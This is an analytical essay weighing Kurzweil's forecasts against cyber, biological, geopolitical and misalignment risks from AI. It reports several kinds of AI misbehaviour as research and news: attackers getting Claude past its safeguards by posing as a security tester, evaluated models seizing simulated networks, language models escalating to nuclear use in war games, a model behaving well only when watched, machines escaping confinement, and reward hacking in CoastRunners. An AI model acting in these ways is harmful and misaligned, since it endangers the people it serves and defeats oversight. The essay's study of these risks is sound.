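The nearest official measure of the benefit comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP. Its *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) covers computer hardware and software, online sales, paid services such as cloud computing and telecommunications, and the budgets of some federal agencies. The accompanying infographic, *Digital Economy*, gives a total of $2.6 trillion for 2022, or 10.0 per cent of GDP. These were still the newest estimates BEA listed in August 2026.

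That total is the value that businesses and agencies add in producing digital goods and services, not the benefit to their users. It leaves out most of what a hospital gains from computerized records, but it includes sales between businesses over computer networks, many of which would presumably have happened by telephone otherwise.

| Yearly damage in the United States, 2025 | What it counts | Amount | Share of $2.6 trillion |
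| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI, malicious software only | Reported losses from ransomware, other malware and botnets | $66 million | 0.0025% |
| FBI, all internet crime | All reported losses, mostly from fraud | $20.9 billion | 0.8% |

Ransomware is software that blocks access to a computer system until the owner pays, and a botnet is a network of computers that criminals have taken over. The $66 million in losses is the figure closest to what Kurzweil had in mind. By this measure he easily passes his own test, because the losses would have to be about 40 times as large to reach 0.1 per cent.

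They may well be that large. The FBI warns that its $32 million figure for ransomware normally excludes lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and the cost of hiring outsiders to repair the damage. Some victims report no loss at all. *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes an estimate of these wider costs by the accountancy firm KPMG. It estimated that significant attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. KPMG counted any successful attack that cost a business at least £500, and put the average cost at almost £195,000.

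If KPMG is right, Kurzweil's figure is too low even if we credit computers with everything the British economy produces. But KPMG used mostly American data and simplified assumptions, and DSIT calls the results indicative. The results cover break-ins by human hackers as well as software that spreads by itself.

The result is worse for Kurzweil if all internet crime is counted. Reported losses are then about 0.8 per cent of the digital economy, about eight times his limit. The BEA's figure for the digital economy is from 2022, but updating it makes little difference. If the digital economy kept growing at its 2022 rate of 6.3 per cent, it would have reached about $3.1 trillion by 2025, and the share would fall to about 0.7 per cent. True losses are probably higher than reported ones. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026)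 multiplies the FBI total by seven, which would bring the share to 5.7 per cent.

It is debatable whether fraud belongs in the test. A romance scammer who asks a pensioner for money is not spreading a virus, and antivirus software cannot stop him. Kurzweil could fairly say that he was writing only about things that copy themselves. But Joy's conclusion was about what technology lets malicious people do, and most of them have found it more profitable to deceive the user than to infect the machine. AI already plays some part in fraud. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of total losses.

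The trend in losses is less favourable to Kurzweil than their level. Losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.877 billion in 2025, while a digital economy growing at 6.3 per cent a year would expand by only about a third in five years. Part of the difference is inflation, and part may be that more victims now report. But the number of complaints rose by only 27 per cent, so most of the increase came from larger losses per complaint. If defences were growing along with the dangers, we would expect the ratio of damage to benefit to stay about the same.

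Kurzweil was right that computers do far more good than harm. Even by the consumer group's estimate, the losses are a small fraction of what the digital economy produces. His much stronger figure holds only for malicious software, and only if we trust the reported losses.

### What helps attackers or defenders more

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The expected harm from attacks in a year is *N* × *p* × *L*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each succeeds, and *L* is the average harm a successful attack does before defenders repair the damage. If a new tool doubles both *N* and *p*, defenders must cut *L* by three-quarters to keep the expected harm from rising.

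The cost of an attack affects *N* most directly. When attacks become cheap, people who couldn't afford them before will try, and experienced criminals will try more often. But the number of attackers doesn't depend only on cost, since many people could already commit terrible crimes cheaply and have no wish to. AI also makes some defensive work cheaper, such as searching a program for mistakes. Defenders can inspect their own systems in full, but attackers need to find only one mistake.

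Speed of repair affects both *L* and *p*. Once a software company has written a correction, it can send it to millions of customers at almost no cost, and the same attack will then fail against everyone who installs it. This is probably the main reason viruses did not destroy the internet. But many organisations are slow to take even simple precautions. DSIT reports that British organisations with a government-approved set of five basic controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations may be more likely to adopt the controls, which would explain some of the difference, but it is still large. In the year to June 2025, the scheme that certifies these controls issued 38,591 basic certificates. Over 600,000 British businesses, 43 per cent of the total, had reported a breach or attack in the previous year. That implies a total of about 1.4 million businesses, of which at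 most about 3 per cent can have obtained a certificate.

Who gets a new tool first also matters. If defenders get it six months early, they can find and fix many weaknesses before attackers know about them. If attackers get it first, or both get it at the same time, defenders have to fix the weaknesses while under attack. A head start helps little if most organisations take longer than that to install the fixes.

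### Hacking with AI

Both attackers and defenders use the Claude models, which Anthropic sells. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm that was testing defences. They used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation without human help.

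The company that sells the model is the source for all of this, and the 80 to 90 per cent figure measures how the attackers divided the work, not how much harm they did. A well-funded state group also differs from the lone fanatic that Joy feared. It probably already had skilled hackers and used AI to attack more targets with fewer of them. The case is therefore better evidence of a rise in the formula's *N* than in its *p*.

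The attackers in this case were using a model that runs on Anthropic's computers, so the company could notice unusual activity and close the accounts. Joy, who expected dangerous knowledge to be freely available, like a recipe, did not foresee this defence. No company can use it once people have their own copies of a capable model.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports controlled tests of a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI first used short exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a vulnerable system. Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

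AISI then tested whether the model could combine many steps into one attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

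A month later AISI tested a newer version. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it took complete control of the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second simulation, which represents an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six on the company network could easily be luck. The success on the second simulation is stronger evidence of improvement, because no earlier model, including the April version of Mythos, had completed it.

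These results are against networks without active defences. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI is building harder tests that include them. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder partway through an attack and disconnect the affected machines. How much this would reduce the success rate is unknown, and the effect will vary a lot between a large bank and a small dental practice.

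Anthropic responded to the abilities of Mythos Preview by restricting access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, an alliance with other companies, including rival AI developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the project in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* as an initiative of more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. Anthropic is trying to improve the offence-defence balance by giving defenders the model first.

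One company's restraint gave defenders a head start of only a few weeks to a few months before a rival launched something similar. AISI's results, published in May, already compared Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That may be enough time for the handful of firms that maintain the most widely used software, but it will not be enough for the British businesses that have yet to adopt five basic controls.

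Sceptics point out that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, because if skill had been the only thing holding criminals back, we would expect to see some large effect. It doesn't tell us why nothing happened. Defenders may have corrected the worst weaknesses in time, the safeguards on the models may have worked, or criminals may simply be slow to change methods that already bring them billions of dollars a year. Only if defenders made the difference does the episode support Kurzweil, and a few months is too short to decide. (The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a separate matter, since nobody told the AI agents to carry it out.)

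### Pathogens

Defences that work against computer viruses rely on features that bodies lack. A company can restore files lost to ransomware if it has kept a separate copy, the first precaution the FBI recommends, but nobody can restore a person that way. A software fix reaches millions of machines soon after someone writes it, while a vaccine takes months at best, and every dose must then be manufactured and given to a patient. In terms of the formula, repair is slow and *L* could be enormous.

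If *L* is large enough, averages are no longer useful. Suppose that defences stop 999 attempts in every 1,000. For computer viruses that would be an excellent record, because the one that gets through does limited damage and defenders learn from it. If a single success could kill a large part of humanity, the important measure is the chance that none succeeds. With 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Kurzweil's ratio of damage to benefit would remain very low until the year an attack succeeded.

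Kurzweil anticipates the objection that computer viruses are not lethal and claims that this fact strengthens his case. He argues that because these viruses rarely kill, more people are willing to write them and society is fairly relaxed about stopping them. When something could kill on a large scale, he expects that the response "will be vastly more intense".

He is probably right that fewer people would release a deadly germ, and this matters. With 10 attempts instead of 1,000, the same defences leave only about a 1 per cent chance that any gets through. Very few people want to kill at random on a vast scale, but for the risk to stay low, they would have to remain few for many decades while the number of people with the ability grows.

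Kurzweil's claim about the response is less convincing, because the defences against an engineered plague may have to be ready before the first attack. People improved their defences against computer viruses over many rounds, after seeing what the viruses did. With a sufficiently deadly germ there might not be a second round. Governments would have to spend heavily on defences against something that has never happened, and it is not encouraging that even basic precautions against hacking, which happens every day, have spread slowly. Kurzweil could fairly answer that hacking is a poor guide because it is seldom fatal, but then the success against computer viruses is also a poor guide to how well people would prepare for a plague.

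The evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks easier is thinner than the evidence on hacking, because researchers cannot run realistic attacks. They can study whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, as Hong and colleagues did in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work with help from language models or with the internet alone. Of those with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

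If the groups were about equal in size, this is four people against five, so the trial gives no sign that the models helped. But it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. It would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate to about 13 per cent, though it would probably have detected a tripling. The trial is therefore hard to reconcile with the upper end of Amodei's "doubling or tripling", but not with the lower end.

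The trial also counts against Joy's belief that knowledge alone would be enough. Everyone in it could look up as much as they liked, and half could also ask an AI model, but about 94 per cent of all participants failed. Laboratory work apparently takes practical skill that beginners do not get from reading instructions. Joy gave too little weight to this obstacle, which would hinder Amodei's untrained attacker but do much less to stop a trained biologist like the one in *The White Plague*. A trial of novices cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

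The participants used models from mid-2025. Results from that period can quickly go out of date: in about a year, models went from completing none of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises to completing 73 per cent. Progress in laboratory work may be slower, because a beginner must still carry out a procedure by hand even when a model explains it well. As of October 2026, no comparable trial with newer models appears to have been published, so the size of any difference is unknown.

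## What if states and companies compete or fight over the machines?

In setting his dates, Kurzweil assumes that factories, research budgets and international trade will carry on more or less normally until 2045, and most other forecasters of machine intelligence assume something similar. *Get Real Ray*, an undated essay by one of his critics, lists crises that could interrupt the progress he expects, including nuclear war, epidemics, financial collapse and climate change. It puts the chance of at least one of ten possible crises at 80 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance of happening, but the correct figure for independent crises is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

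A crisis would not necessarily delay the machines. The trend in computing that Kurzweil relies on continued through the Depression and two world wars, and wartime governments paid for some of the first electronic computers. But the trend may be more fragile now than in 1940, because a single company in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

### Kurzweil on war

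In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil spends five pages (330 to 334) on warfare, almost entirely on equipment. He was one of five members of a group that advised the US Army on research, and he is largely uncritical of the Army's plans for swarms of small robots, sensors the size of a pinhead and aircraft as small as bumblebees. He thinks it will be neither desirable nor feasible for people to control each weapon. He writes that the only way to counter an enemy's nanoweapons will be to have nanotechnology of one's own. This describes an arms race, but he does not ask how it might end.

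Kurzweil claims that wars are becoming less deadly as weapons become more precise. In an interview for *Robot wars* (Ball, 2005), he put American deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, the Balkans and Iraq at around a thousand, compared with something like 100,000 in Vietnam. A reviewer in h+ Magazine objects that the United States may owe much of its success to fighting vulnerable countries. Kurzweil's figures also exclude the other side's dead, and they are little guide to how deadly a war between the United States and China would be.

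Kurzweil had been more guarded twelve years earlier. In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, Kurzweil (1993) imagined two societies sending their machines to fight in a remote place such as outer space, after which the loser would have to submit. But he warned that nothing guaranteed wars would be fought this way, because some strategists would still want to hold civilian populations hostage.

Kurzweil goes further in his 2024 book. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an article adapted from it, Kurzweil (2024) accepts that superintelligence could be decisive in war and that military powers therefore have strong incentives to race for it. He adds that a race would increase the risk of misuse and make developers more likely to neglect safety. He thus accepts most of what the critics had been saying. His remedies are international declarations, better institutions and the continued advance of ethical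 ideals, which he credits with a large fall in violence over recent centuries. Honigmann (2024) calls him "a master of all sciences except politics" in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review of the book.

### Hibbard and Warwick on competition

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought Kurzweil's 2005 book was good but that it failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, argues that AI without regulation will simply extend the military and economic competition that already exists:

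1. The wealthy and powerful will be the first to own intelligent machines or to enhance their own brains.
2. They will use this advantage to compete, as they use their present advantages, and the gap between winners and losers will widen.
3. Eventually some people will be further above others in intelligence than people now are above their pets.
4. The winners will still have all their competitive instincts, and may respect the losers about as much as people now respect pets.

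Nobody in this argument has to commit a crime, and no machine has to malfunction. (Hibbard also discusses how to give machines the right values, which is a separate problem.)

Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us". Hibbard asks "But which of us?" and points out that one could defend unregulated nuclear weapons the same way, since people build and control those too. He also sees an inconsistency, since Kurzweil's book recommends an open free market in AI and opposes secretive government programmes, but in October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy wrote a newspaper article opposing publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil could answer that the genome is close to a recipe for one weapon, whereas AI has countless ordinary uses. That would justify different rules for AI, but not an absence of rules. In 2024 Kurzweil repeated that AI will be us,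 still without saying which of us he meant.

Kurzweil has a better reply in his 2005 book, where he says that new technologies start out expensive and unreliable and end up almost free. He put the delay between early and late adopters at about a decade and expected it to halve by the mid-2010s. But at the pace of improvement he reports, someone five years behind gets only about a thirteenth as much computing power per dollar. This hardly matters with mobile phones, because early owners cannot stop others from buying them, but an army with thirteen times its rival's computing power might be able to stop the rival from catching up.

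Kevin Warwick, a British robotics researcher, had applied a similar argument to weapons in *March of the Machines* (1997). He expected arms races to put growing pressure on governments to let military robots act without human approval, and he thought they would find it hard to resist. Kurzweil's 1993 article helps explain why. He predicted that encounters between advanced weapons would take seconds or even milliseconds, too fast for human reflexes. A side whose officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot will lose to a side whose weapons fire on their own. Both sides therefore have a reason to remove the officer, but neither has gained an advantage once both have done so.

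Warwick concluded that a takeover by machines was all but inevitable. That doesn't follow from the arms race alone, because a missile can choose its own target without being able to run a country. But his prediction about autonomy looks sound, and Kurzweil largely agrees with it. In 2024 Kurzweil asked whether anyone would want their own side to observe a ban on autonomous weapons if the enemy did not. He reported that China was the only major military power to have endorsed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and that it later said it wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development.

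Governments have made more progress on nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only the launch decision. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and their analysis includes systems that one country uses against another's nuclear weapons and command networks.

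### How a race works

Competition can produce a result that every competitor dislikes. Suppose countries A and B are both developing AGI. Each can be cautious, testing every system thoroughly before building a stronger one, or it can rush. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B is cautious | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is cautious** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
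| **A rushes** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

1. If A is sure that B will be cautious, A compares 4 with 3 and chooses caution.
2. If A is sure that B will rush, A compares 0 with 1 and rushes too.
3. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *q*, caution is worth 4*q* on average and rushing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Caution is better only if *q* is more than one half.
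4. B makes the same calculation. If A suspects that B distrusts it, A has a reason to expect B to rush, and therefore to rush first.

Both countries can end up with 1 point when both wanted 4, although neither is greedy or aggressive. All they lack is enough trust.

If the prize for winning alone rises from 3 to 5, each country does better by rushing whatever the other does, and trust no longer helps. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two captured criminals betray each other although both would do better if both kept quiet. RAND, an American research organisation that often works on defence, has applied it to the United States and China. In RAND's mathematical model, each country weighs the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks of going fast, so believing that the prize is large can lead both to rush even if they are wrong.

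Other changes make caution more attractive. Here are A's points in each case:

| Situation | A is cautious: B cautious / B rushes | A rushes: B cautious / B rushes | A's better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original game | 4 / 0 | 3 / 1 | Depends on trust |
| Larger prize for winning alone | 4 / 0 | 5 / 1 | Rush |
| Each side can detect a rush in time to match it | 4 / 1 | 1 / 1 | Caution |
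| A has a large lead | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 | Caution |
| Every country that rushes costs both sides 2 points | 4 / −2 | 1 / −3 | Caution |

Verification works by removing the advantage of rushing in secret, so inspectors would have to detect a rush quickly. They can see a new data centre from the air, but they might miss a better training method that runs on computers a country already has. Fear of disaster can restrain countries without inspectors, but both sides have to feel it. If country A thinks rushing is dangerous and country B thinks only of the larger prize, B will rush and A will come second.

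A country with a large lead can slow down, as Amodei hoped democracies would if they denied their rivals advanced chips. But a large lead is also the change most likely to frighten the country's rivals.

### Anthropic's policy and the US-China channel

Companies face much the same choice over customers and investment. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

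The policy makes sense for a single company. If Anthropic stops and less careful rivals continue, Anthropic loses its influence over the technology and the world may be no safer. Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, says that people have used this kind of reasoning to defeat efforts to restrain fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI, arguing that if we don't build these things, someone else will build them first.

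However, at most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does. If every company adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause during the closest races, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's head has written at length about the dangers of AI, and his company still gave up an unconditional promise to stop. This is good evidence for the kind of pressure Hibbard described, but not for how much harm that pressure will do.

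On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The breach at Hugging Face in July makes this example plausible.

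The channel may therefore prevent an accident from turning into a war, but neither government can use it to check how fast the other is developing AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept building missiles.

Little has followed so far. In a statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). On 29 September Trump promised never to hold the industry back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The next exchange is due by November.

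### Striking before a rival gains the lead

A country that expects to lose a race may attack while it still can. Hugo de Garis built a forecast around this idea in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper he wrote while working on artificial brains at Xiamen University in China. He predicts a war late this century over whether to build godlike machines, and calls the supporters Cosmists and the opponents Terrans. The Terrans fear that the machines will exterminate humanity, and they know it will be too late to fight once the machines exist, so they plan to strike first. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves in advance.

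De Garis expects billions of deaths. He extrapolates from about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. An exponential curve from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945 reaches about 9 billion by 2090, but that is close to everybody on Earth, which should make us doubt the curve. Even if the curve were right, it would predict only how many people a war would kill, not how likely the war is. He also reports that his audiences divide roughly evenly over whether to build the machines, but people who attend lectures on such machines are probably not typical voters.

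His point about timing holds even without Cosmists or Terrans. Suppose the leaders of country B think there is a probability *p* that A will gain a decisive lead, that B would then lose *L*, and that an attack would prevent this with probability *s*. The attack would prevent an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *L*, so it looks worthwhile if B expects to lose less than that by attacking. If *p* is 20 per cent and *s* is 50 per cent, B's leaders would accept a war in which B lost up to a tenth of *L*. If *L* is the loss of the country's independence, a tenth of it is still a great deal. If an attack would only delay A by a few months, *s* is close to zero and B has little reason to fight.

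Burdette and Demelash argue in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI, that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is higher still if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty might make leaders fear the worst, or it might make them reluctant to take a great risk over a danger whose size and date they don't know.

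The optimistic forecasts encourage these beliefs. A general who accepted Amodei's picture of a country of geniuses would have more reason to attack than one who thought it exaggerated. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence that such beliefs matter. It reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. These were exercises rather than real decisions, but the result fits the larger prize in the race table.

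*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that the threat of attack might keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each country would watch its rivals' projects and threaten any that came close to superintelligence, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with bombs. Since each country would expect its own project to fail, none would rush. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

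The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A nuclear power retaliates only after an attack that everybody can see, but under MAIM a country has to act first, based on its own estimate of how close a rival is to superintelligence, which could easily be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises another problem. If companies learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, these milder threats will stop working and the whole arrangement will depend on the threat of missile strikes, which is dangerously unstable.

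Other writers want to reduce the reasons to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, recommend a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win an all-out race. This lowers *L* in the formula. A country that can survive coming second has less reason to start a war to avoid it. It is doubtful that any country could do so against a real superintelligence, and if Kurzweil is right about what such machines can do, resilience may protect a country for only a few years.

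### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders in a crisis may ask AI systems for advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models by having copies of each model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and the simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither. All five models escalated to some degree, often unpredictably. They tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

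Newer models have not been obviously less aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models never chose to surrender. They used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but rarely launched full-scale nuclear attacks.

The two rates are not comparable, because Payne built his games around nuclear confrontation and Rivera and colleagues did not. Neither study had people play the same games, so we don't know whether human players would have done better. A model may also act differently in a game than it would in a real crisis, or imitate the many stories about nuclear war in its training data. The results are a good reason not to let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi had already agreed not to allow that. They are weaker evidence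 about what happens when a model only advises a president who has other advisers and who might die in the war.

### Trade, democracy and the balance of power

Kurzweil told Ball that conventional wars would become less common because decentralised communication such as the internet spreads democracy, and democracies tend not to fight each other. But the internet has not made China a democracy in the two decades since, and Honigmann notes that democracy had recently been declining when Kurzweil's 2024 book came out. The argument is therefore little reason to expect peace between the two countries most likely to race.

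James Canton, another futurist, argues in the U.S. Air Force's *Technology convergence could prevent war, futurist says* that linked markets favour peace and that rational states will see war with one another as futile. The race table gives his argument some support. If peace and trade raise the value of mutual caution from 4 to 6, A should be cautious whenever it thinks B is more than 25 per cent likely to be cautious, instead of 50 per cent. With the larger prize for winning alone, a race is certain when mutual caution is worth 4, but raising that value to 6 can make the race avoidable, because A should then be cautious if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to be.

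History gives some support to both sides. European countries traded heavily with each other in 1914 and went to war anyway. After 1945, as Bess points out, Western Europe went from a devastating war to the Maastricht Treaty in about four decades, and war among its countries is now almost unthinkable. But those countries built common institutions as well as trade. The United States and China share much weaker institutions, and the plan to deny autocracies advanced chips, which Amodei supports, would reduce the trade that is supposed to keep them at peace.

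A different reply is that competition protects us, because rivals prevent any one country or company from dominating the rest. Kurzweil wants AI's powers to be widely distributed for much the same reason. If several countries stay level, the prize for winning is smaller, but none of them has a lead that would let it slow down safely. Amodei wants democracies to have that kind of lead, so a government cannot follow both his plan and Kurzweil's, though each man can present his own as a way to prevent disaster.

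Kurzweil is also encouraged that nuclear war has not happened, although most people around him thought it almost inevitable when he was growing up. Luck may be part of the reason, as Bess's example of the Cuban crisis suggests, but governments have also shown real restraint for more than eighty years. They would have to give up more to show restraint over AI. Unlike leaving missiles in their silos, which deprives citizens of nothing they use, holding back a country's best AI systems may also mean holding back medicines, profits and tax revenue.

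## What if the machines do not do what their makers intend?

Kurzweil is confident about avoiding misalignment mainly because he expects people to merge with the machines. In the 2005 book he writes that AI will be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and will reflect our values because it will be us. If he is right, there will be no separate superintelligence to control.

Hibbard's question, which of us, is as awkward here as it was for competition between countries. A machine that shares one person's values may still threaten everybody else, so merging could turn a problem of misalignment into one of misuse or conflict. Kurzweil once came close to admitting this in a reply to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had urged engineers to connect brains to computers as quickly as possible so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. A mailing-list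 post, *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, quotes Kurzweil as replying that people can shape AI to reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". Altman raises the same difficulty in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of views on the singularity, where he asks whose values AI should follow if different parts of humanity disagree.

The dates in Kurzweil's forecast are a bigger problem. He expects machines to match people in 2029 and the merger to be complete by 2045. Even if merging eventually makes AI safe, something else has to keep it safe during the 16 years in between, when machines are at least as capable as people but still largely separate from them. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. Some people might have implants well before 2045, but this would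 not help much if the most powerful machines were still in data centres.

Fortune also quotes a version of Kurzweil's argument that does not depend on implants. He says people have already put language and purpose into machines, and that doing so expands who we are: "It did not come from Mars. We created that." This version avoids the problem with the dates, but it is much less reassuring because people create plenty of things that accidentally harm them. A model that learns from human writing also learns how people deceive each other, as well as what they think is right.

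The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person could survive the merger. She warns in the same collection that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. The philosopher David Chalmers is more hopeful and, according to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a summary of his paper, recommends that people move their minds into a computer gradually and enhance them afterward. Going slowly might help, since people already survive losing most of what they knew and wanted at age five. But Schneider worries about the amount of change as well as its speed, and Kurzweil expects the artificial part of the mind to outgrow the biological part by a factor of millions.

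Her objection matters more for someone who hopes to live forever than for everyone else's safety. If an enhanced being kept the original person's values, the fact that it was, strictly speaking, a different person would not make it more dangerous. It could be dangerous if its values changed, and merging does not guarantee that they would stay the same.

### Containing a machine or shaping what it wants

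Kurzweil offers little defence against dangerous AI if people and machines stay separate. He concedes in his 2005 book that "no purely technical strategy" will work against it, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round a lesser one's measures. Hibbard was puzzled that Kurzweil's main pages on dangerous scenarios cover genetic engineering and nanorobots but not AI.

Altman also had doubts about containment. In a 2015 blog post, he considered keeping self-improving software on computers with no outside connection and requiring a person to approve each step. He was not very optimistic that this would prevent anything except accidents, because "humans will always be the weak link". *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the post and OpenAI's admission that people will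 not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

Kurzweil's "always" is too strong, because even a very intelligent machine can't escape confinement if there is no way out. But large computer systems usually have undiscovered flaws, and the staff who run them make mistakes, either of which could provide one.

Hibbard answers that engineers should design the machine so that it does not want to get round its limits. He accepts that some people will build machines with other values, and proposes using the well-behaved machines to detect and eliminate those. He calls this very difficult but necessary, and Kurzweil says the same about defences against engineered germs and nanorobots. Chalmers would both build suitable values into the machines and keep the first ones inside virtual worlds.

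Anthropic now tries something close to Hibbard's idea. It trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In a passage that Fortune quotes, Amodei says the document encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful person. Altman told Fortune that he gets nervous when he hears that people think they can continue training because "their model is a nice guy".

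His nervousness is reasonable, because good values are hard to verify from outside. A machine with good values may look exactly like one that behaves well because it has detected that it is being watched. Engineers also have to get the values right before the machine becomes too capable to correct.

### A boat that never finishes the race

Even in a simple game, a machine can score well without doing what its makers intended. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying many actions and coming to repeat the ones that earned more reward. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the program was rewarded for those points.

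The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The program scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, without ever having to finish the course.

The designers could add a bonus for finishing, but they cannot choose a safe one unless they know how long the boat can keep circling. Suppose the full course takes 100 seconds and earns 40 points, while circling earns 3 points every 6 seconds. A boat that circles for 100 seconds earns 50 points, so a bonus of more than 10 would make finishing the better choice. But if the boat can circle for 1,000 seconds, it earns 500 points, and the bonus has to be more than 460.

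A better repair changes the rewards given along the way. DeepMind (2020) explains that such intermediate rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". For the boat, the potential could be its distance along the course, and the reward for each move would be the change in that distance. If we ignore any discount for later rewards, these rewards add up to the overall change in distance, so a full circle back to the starting point earns nothing.

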